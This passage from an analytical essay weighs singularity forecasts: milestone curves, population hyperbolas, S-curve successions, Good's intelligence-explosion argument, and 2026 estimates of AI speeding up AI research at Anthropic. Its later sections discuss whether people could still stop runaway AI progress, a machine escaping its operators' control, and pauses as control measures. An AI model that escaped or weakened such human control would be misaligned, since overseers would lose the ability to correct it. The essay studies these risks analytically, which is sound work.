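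This is a reasonable argument that complexity can't grow forever in a closed system. But the Earth receives energy from the sun, and Modis himself calls the world of his milestones an open system. The sun is near the middle of its life, which he takes as rough support for a peak in complexity near the present. That midpoint is uncertain by hundreds of millions of years, so we can't use it to predict whether complexity will fall in the 2020s.

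### The milestones that were due

Modis tested his curve against an alternative by fitting both an exponential and a logistic curve to his earlier list of 28 milestones, which ran from the Big Bang to the internet. He published the dates that each curve implied.

| Next milestones | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
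| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Milestones would have been arriving every six days by 2022 if complexity had followed the exponential curve. Modis judged that none of the five had appeared and that his logistic forecast therefore still held. This was a better test than most singularity forecasts have had, because the dates were published before most of the deadlines passed.

In 2025 Modis counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, 28 years after the internet. The logistic forecast for that gap was 38 years and the exponential forecast was 14, so the logistic was closer but still ten years too late. The new milestone also moved the estimated peak from the mid-1990s, in his 2012 chapter, to milestone 13.75, or about 2016. If adding a milestone makes the estimated peak later, the data may not have reached a peak yet.

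The result of the test depends on who chooses the milestones. In 2012, Modis wrote that there was no obvious candidate for a new milestone and doubted that Facebook belonged on the list, but in his 2025 table he put social media in the same cluster as AI. Someone who preferred the exponential curve could choose smartphones and social media for 2009, deep learning for 2015, gene editing for 2018, mRNA vaccines for 2020 and AI's prediction of protein structures for 2021. Modis would answer, probably rightly, that most of these matter less than the internet. But he assumed that his milestones were equally important without measuring their importance, so he has no rule for rejecting someone else's choices.

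A fairer test would fix the rule in advance. For example, a panel could agree now on how many people an invention must affect, and how soon, and then apply the same threshold to past centuries. A decade or more without a qualifying event would count against the exponential, while two or three events before 2040 would count against Modis's curve.

### Curves that become infinite

With its exponent rounded to 1, Korotayev's formula for Modis's older list is

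milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

where *t* is the calendar year. It gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around AD 29. For Panov's list, the numerator is about 1.9 and the date is 2027. Korotayev criticizes Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential, because an exponential curve fits the milestones much worse.

Modis's newer dates show why an exponential curve fits worse. Between the Industrial Revolution and the internet, the rate of milestones doubled about once a century. If it had always doubled that fast, then when agriculture began, the wait for the next milestone would have been about 10<sup>30</sup> years, far longer than the age of the universe.

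Modis's exponential doesn't have this problem because it is a function of the milestone's number, not of calendar time. It is the same curve as Korotayev's hyperbola. If each wait is a fixed fraction *r* of the previous one, the total time left after a milestone followed by a wait of *w* years is *w* + *rw* + *r*²*w* + …, or *w*/(1 − *r*). The number of milestones per year, 1/*w*, is therefore 1/(1 − *r*) divided by the time left. In Modis's exponential *r* is 0.47, so the numerator is 1.9, close to Korotayev's 2.05.

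The curves have similar shapes but become infinite at different dates. Modis's exponential does so around 2022 and Korotayev's hyperbola in 2029, though both describe nearly the same list. Panov, using another method, calculated 2004 from a list for which Korotayev's method gives 2027. Even an R² of 0.999 evidently doesn't fix the date to within twenty years. The historian Henry Adams made an even older forecast by extrapolating from the growth of coal mining. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

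If we start from the internet in 1995, Korotayev's formula for Modis's list puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. An enthusiast could match these dates to AlexNet, GPT-3, the first reasoning models and AI's solutions to open mathematical problems. Modis treats all four as parts of one milestone. So whether history since 1995 fits a hyperbola or a curve near its peak depends on whether we count AI as one milestone or four.

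Korotayev argues that acceleration ended around the early 1970s and that the formula's date, 2029, marks the general period in which growth changes from speeding up to slowing down. He therefore doesn't expect an explosion that year. His main evidence is the history of world population.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published the best-known hyperbola of this kind in the journal *Science*. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian American physicist who studied self-regulating systems. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, he and his colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past world population. Their formula was

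population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the curve goes to infinity. In 1960, with 67 years left, population would double in about 33 years. In 2016 it would double in about five years, and at the end of 2025 in less than six months.

The decimal date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster chose Friday the 13th as a joke because it was his birthday. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The day passed three weeks ago, when a little over 8 billion people were alive.

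| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula remained fairly accurate until about 1993, whereas Korotayev sees population leaving the hyperbola from the early 1970s. The dates differ because a total can stay close to a curve for decades after its growth rate has left it. As the table shows, actual population was ahead of the formula when growth began to slow, so the formula's figure did not overtake it until the early 1990s. The percentage growth rate showed the change much earlier. It peaked in the 1960s at just over 2 percent a year and had fallen to about 1.7 percent by 1990, when the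 formula required 2.7 percent.

Korotayev explains the earlier acceleration with a feedback loop. More people make more inventions, and better technology, especially in farming, lets more people survive. If technology improves in proportion to the number of inventors, and population grows as fast as technology allows, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population. His simplified formula, with 215 billion in the numerator and an exponent of 1, gives annual growth of about 0.5 percent for a world of 1 billion people and 1.4 percent for 3 billion. At today's population it gives 3.8 percent, but the actual rate is below 1 percent.

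The loop broke because people began to have fewer children, even though they could have fed more. As living standards, education and access to contraception improved, birth rates fell, and better technology no longer led to faster population growth. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) notes that, according to the 1960 paper, people could keep overcoming limits on food because, unlike bacteria, they can think. Their ability to choose smaller families turned out to matter as much.

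Rocha (2026) discussed the paper with von Foerster and reports, in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, that he didn't believe in the date. He expected social, biological or ecological limits to regulate population, and wanted people to limit it themselves before scarcity did. His formula showed that the trend had to end before 2027, but not how or when.

The same limitation applies to Korotayev's milestone formulas. They can't continue past their singularity dates, but that doesn't show that innovation has to slow as population growth did. Population growth slowed because families changed, not because people stopped inventing. The studies Korotayev cites that find slower economic and scientific growth since the 1970s are more relevant to his claim.

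His population theory also implies that if population stopped growing, milestones would stop accelerating but would not become rarer, which differs from both a singularity and Modis's decline. His formulas for Panov's milestones and for population have the same denominator, so together they imply one milestone per year for every 114 billion people. If that relationship still holds, a world of 8.2 billion people should have a milestone about every 14 years. If population levels off near 10 billion, the gap between milestones should settle at about 11 years.

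### When one technology replaces another

Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by arguing that when one technology levels off, a successor takes over. Fisher and Severini describe this pattern as a cascade of S-curves. His best example is computing, which moved from electromechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then single transistors, then chips, while computing power per dollar kept rising.

But succession alone doesn't produce exponential growth. Suppose a new technology arrives every 20 years. If the technologies have ceilings of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the series grows by about 12 percent a year. If the ceilings are 10, 50, 90 and 100, each technology still levels off and gives way to a better one, but the series follows an S-curve. Whether the series grows exponentially depends on how much each successor improves on the last and how soon it arrives.

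Modis makes this objection in his 2012 chapter. He argues that a series of small S-curves fits inside a larger one, which also levels off. His example is the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. In his model, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter toward both ends. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, treating Windows XP as the midpoint because it had lasted longest before its replacement. Later versions had shorter lives, so he expected the series to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, from 2015 to 2021, longer than XP had.

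Two of his other forecasts from that chapter also set the ceiling too low, which shows that a fitted S-curve can underestimate growth. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of the population within ten years, but well over half of people there were online by 2022. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before Moore's law ended. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, an 11-fold increase. Modis was right that growth would slow, since doubling every two years would have meant a 32-fold increase.

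Testing Kurzweil's claim would require a single, consistent measure. Computing power per dollar is a good choice if the type of operation stays the same. Chipmakers now advertise speeds for operations on 4-bit numbers, which take far less circuitry than the 32-bit operations used in older comparisons, so part of the apparent growth comes from the switch to simpler operations. One would then record when each technology began to level off, when its successor overtook it, and whether the combined growth rate held.

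The test must also include technologies that had no lasting successor, because someone who looks only at computing will overestimate how reliably successors arrive. Jets replaced propeller airliners in the 1950s, and speeds roughly doubled. Concorde later flew at twice the speed of sound, but airlines retired it in 2003, and most passengers still fly at about the speed of a 1960s jet.

Computing gives Kurzweil partial support. When the speed of ordinary processors stalled in the 2000s, graphics chips that do many calculations at once took over much of the growth, as his theory predicts. But in 2025, $1,000 still bought less than a tenth of the speed he had forecast for 2023, so graphics chips didn't keep the growth rate rising. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits built from molecules to follow the flat silicon chip. If they or another new technology provide more operations per dollar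 than silicon at the same precision, and growth at least keeps its present pace, that would support him. If silicon's improvements keep getting smaller and nothing overtakes it, the cascade will have ended in computing, the field where his evidence was strongest.

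## What would make growth a point of no return?

A successor to silicon could keep computing power growing for decades without people losing control of anything. The last premise behind the charts is that machines will pass a point of no return, a threshold after which a process sustains itself and nobody can stop or reverse it. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg lists nine meanings writers have given the word "singularity" and notes that they often combine things that need not happen together. Three of them matter here: growth starts to feed itself, people can no longer predict what comes next, or people lose the ability to stop the growth.

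### Three separate claims

Each of these can happen without the others. Growth in a savings account feeds itself, because the interest earns interest, but the owner can predict the balance exactly and close the account on any day.

A system can become unpredictable without growing. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which producers repeatedly adjust their output to the last price. For some combinations of supply and demand, small uncertainties grow exponentially while the price stays within the same range. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, it grows from 1 percent to more than 100 percent in seven steps.

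An act can also be irreversible without any growth. Once a company has published a model's weights and others have copied them, it can't take them back, whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion.

A rising curve of network size establishes none of the three claims. Networks grew because companies paid for larger ones and engineers built them, but the curve would look the same if each network had designed the next. Detecting feedback would require measuring how much each generation of machines speeds up work on the following one.

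The curve also shows little about how predictable the future is. If it is smooth, people can forecast the size of future networks quite well, but not their abilities, which aren't on the chart. Kurzweil's comparison with an event horizon is about those abilities.

The fact that growth continued along the curve doesn't show that nobody could have stopped it. World population followed a hyperbola for centuries, then departed from it when people chose to have smaller families. Sandberg likewise concludes that historical trend data can probably neither support nor refute the claims about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

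### The thresholds of von Neumann, Turing and Good

The idea that complexity has a critical level is older than the charts. Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951) describes a machine that builds other machines from loose parts floating around it. One component builds whatever a set of instructions describes, a second copies the instructions, and a third controls the other two. The controller makes the first component build a new machine and the second copy the instructions, then inserts the copy into the new machine. If the instructions describe these same three components, the machine has reproduced itself, and its offspring can do so too. Without the copying step, the offspring would have no instructions and could not reproduce.

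Von Neumann inferred that complication is probably "degenerative" at low levels, meaning that a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. Above some minimum level, machines can build their equals or something more complex. He gave no figure for that level. His construction depends on the machine's ability to read and copy a description, so a pile of parts a million times larger would still fall below the minimum if nothing in it did the copying.

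Crossing von Neumann's threshold makes growing complexity possible, but isn't enough to produce it. To build something more complex than itself, the machine needs longer instructions, and his theory doesn't explain where better instructions come from. He compared the instructions to genes and random changes in them to mutations, most of which are lethal.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested that ideas behave in minds like neutrons in an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. If each idea leads on average to *m* further ideas, the total number of ideas, including the first, is 1 + *m* + *m*² + …. The total is 2 if *m* is 0.5, 10 if *m* is 0.9 and 100 if *m* is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

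Turing's comparison of a mind to an atomic pile supports the charts less than it seems to. A pile becomes critical by growing, but Turing thought that most human minds are below the threshold and a small proportion above it, and healthy human brains don't differ enough in size to explain that. He also doubted that size would be the obstacle for machines. He put the brain's storage at between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> bits, expected 10<sup>9</sup> to be enough for a machine to pass as a person in a written conversation, and considered the problem "mainly one of programming". He classed the comparison among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than as proof.

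Even a real chain reaction isn't necessarily a point of no return. Nuclear reactor operators keep one going for months, then stop it by inserting rods that absorb neutrons.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) made the argument for an intelligence explosion that most later writers repeat. Good argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

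Good's argument depends on a machine's ability to design machines, not on its size. A machine with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would not start an intelligence explosion if it were bad at design. A machine that was better than people at AI research but couldn't cook or drive might start one, so Good's condition is stricter than his argument requires. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects to treating human intelligence as the tipping point, and asks whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. Good specified the cleverest, but that doesn't address Walsh's further point that a machine could surpass everyone and still not be good enough to set off an explosion.

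### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Whether Good's process explodes depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. A simple equation expresses this:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*<sup>*r*</sup>

*I* is the machines' ability to design machines, *k* sets the initial speed, and *r* is the strength of the feedback. Doubling *I* doubles the rate of progress if *r* is 1, raises it by 41 percent if *r* is 0.5, and quadruples it if *r* is 2.

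If *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.05 per year, ability initially rises by 5 percent a year in all three cases. After *t* years, *I* is (1 + 0.025*t*)² for *r* = 0.5, e<sup>0.05*t*</sup> for *r* = 1 and 1/(1 − 0.05*t*) for *r* = 2.

| Year | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |

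Growth feeds on itself in all three curves, but only the one with *r* = 2 becomes infinite, in year 20. So even if machines help to build better machines, an explosion need not follow.

Early data hardly distinguish the three cases. After five years the highest value is only 5 percent above the lowest, and no test of ability is that precise. The gap is clear by year 10, but only to someone who already knows *k*. An exponential with a growth rate of 7 percent also reaches 2.00 in year 10, and in year 5 it is 6 percent above the curve for *r* = 2. By year 20, the exponential has reached 4 and the curve for *r* = 2 is infinite.

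Two formulas that Sandberg reviews are even harder to tell apart. In one, *I* grows at the rate *I*(1 + log *I*), and in the other at *I*(1 + log² *I*), where log is the natural logarithm. Both start at 1. At time 1, the first has reached 5.6 and the second 4.7, so an observer would wrongly pick the first as the faster. At time 1.5, the first is at about 33 and the second is above a million, and the second becomes infinite shortly afterward.

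An *r* above 1 also doesn't mean an explosion is near. In the simple equation, growth becomes infinite at year 1/(*k*(*r* − 1)). With *k* at 0.05, that is year 40 if *r* is 1.5 and year 200 if *r* is 1.1. Sandberg takes such a point as a sign that some factor outside the model will take over before then.

The date also depends on resources. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modeled a research community that buys machines as capable as its members. The machines speed up progress in computing, which makes the next machines cheaper. Sandberg reports that if the first year's spending adds as much research capacity as the whole community already has, the model reaches infinity in less than five years. With a hundredth of the spending, it still reaches infinity, but takes a little over 21 years.

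### Reasons to expect diminishing returns

Ed Felten thinks the feedback may be far too weak for an explosion. In a second post for CITP, he points out that chess computers' processing power and algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, while their playing strength rose in a nearly straight line. He measured strength in Elo points; a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 percent. If designing machines is like playing chess, the rate of progress is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence after time *T* grows roughly as *T* log *T*. It would then only slightly more than double between year 100 and year 200.

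Whether growth counts as a point of no return depends partly on how ability is measured. Elo ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in odds. Walsh points out more generally that exponential growth on one scale is linear growth on another, so a value of *r* can't be interpreted without knowing the scale.

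Small gains can also have large effects. Chess programs surpassed every human player despite diminishing returns. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the best chess program of 2016, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882. The program would be expected to score about 94 percent in single games and to win more than 99 percent of five-game matches.

But that reply supports the claim that superhuman machines would be important, not that there would be an explosion. A chess program doesn't improve faster because it wins more games. Chess programs don't design chess programs, so their history shows what happens when people make the improvements. Felten says that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, but his argument does show that Good was not justified in saying an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

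In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. They thought the software for a singularity would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, which the brake would delay. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes the alternatives they considered, which were duplicating a brain or creating something equivalent from scratch.

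Language models are evidence against Allen and Greaves's assumption about cognition, because they acquired broad abilities through training on text while neuroscience still has no full account of how people think. Good had made the same assumption when he wrote that designers would need to understand more about the brain, human thought or both.

Progress does get harder to sustain, however. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Progress continued because the number of researchers rose by about 7 percent a year. A profession that has to recruit and train people can't grow that fast forever. If machines could do the research, a company could add researchers by copying a program as often as it could afford the chips. The supply of researchers might then grow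 faster than the difficulty of the problems, and the outcome would depend on whether it did.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued that the difficulty of designing smarter minds would grow faster than their intelligence. If designing a mind becomes four times as hard when its intelligence doubles, he reasoned, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself, which would give a successor 100 percent as intelligent. He adds that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation, and that with more chips the AI could do the extra computation the next step requires.

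Another of Walsh's objections repeats Turing's arithmetic in reverse. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, a machine can improve itself infinitely often and never become more than twice as intelligent. The arithmetic is right, but it is also true that improvements that don't shrink add up without limit. Walsh gives reasons to expect improvements to shrink, chiefly the record of AI up to 2016, but doesn't measure how fast they shrink.

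Walsh's best objection is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns tasks. People learn new skills all their lives but hardly ever become better at learning in general. Walsh noted in 2016 that speech recognition networks had contributed nothing to the design of better networks, which was a fair description of systems with a single skill. But a model that can write programs and run experiments can work on learning algorithms directly, so the question now is how much such work speeds up progress.

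Walsh also argues that intelligence may have limits, as speed does, though he grants that people may not be near them. Branwen answers that a runaway train doesn't have to approach the speed of light, only escape its operators' control. An intelligence explosion that ended well above the human level could still be a point of no return. But this changes the subject from growth to control, and a machine doesn't escape control merely by being intelligent.

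Finally, Walsh appeals to computational complexity. If the time needed to solve a problem doubles with each added element, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more elements. But such doubling usually describes the hardest cases and exact answers. For the traveling-salesman problem, a standard hard problem that asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, Branwen reports a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05 percent of the best possible. Walsh accepts that shortcuts like these work in practice. He also accepts that some problems will be too hard for any machine, but those problems would be too hard for people too, so they don't show that machines must stay near our level. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but without runaway growth.

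### Feedback measured in 2026

For half a century nobody could test these arguments, because no machine did much AI research. In 2026 the research organization METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR reviewed internal test results, computing budgets, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

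METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent.

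The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so they are a doubtful guide to messier work.

It is still the most direct evidence that the feedback exists, and it weakens Walsh's claim that ability at tasks doesn't carry over to improving the learner. It is harder to say whether *r* exceeds 1. If METR's index works like a logarithm, as Elo ratings do, then steady exponential growth appears on it as a straight line, and a steeper line means that the percentage growth rate has risen. An *r* above 1 would steepen the line, but so would a single tool that doubled everyone's speed once and brought no further gains. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong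 diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which is evidence only against an early halt.

The forecasts built on these figures show the same uncertainty as the table of curves. Lifland and colleagues estimated when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if it must match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and a later date if it must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

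Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written by Cotra's colleagues, considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Such a threshold marks a pace of research, so a company can cross it while its staff can still switch everything off.

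### Can anyone still stop?

A leading AI company can still hold back its own work, as Anthropic showed in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment with its developers' intentions, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

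The delay is long for a competitor but does little to slow the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

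Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. By Lifland's median estimates, 14-day waits, if kept up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work.

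Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They find that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their agreement with Lifland isn't independent support, since they used the same group's model. All these figures assume strong feedback, and if feedback is weak, there is less of an explosion to delay.

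In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that these tools don't yet exist, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Vinge predicted this pressure in 1993. It can take away the practical ability to stop long before any machine resists being switched off, even if *r* is well below 1.

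Amodei thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree about what rivals would do, and we can't resolve that disagreement by measuring networks.

Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", which fits Turing's atomic pile analogy. Physicists can calculate how far to insert a rod because they have measured how many neutrons each fission releases, but AI companies have only rough estimates of the corresponding number. Lifland values the 14-day experiment partly because it would give the companies practice.
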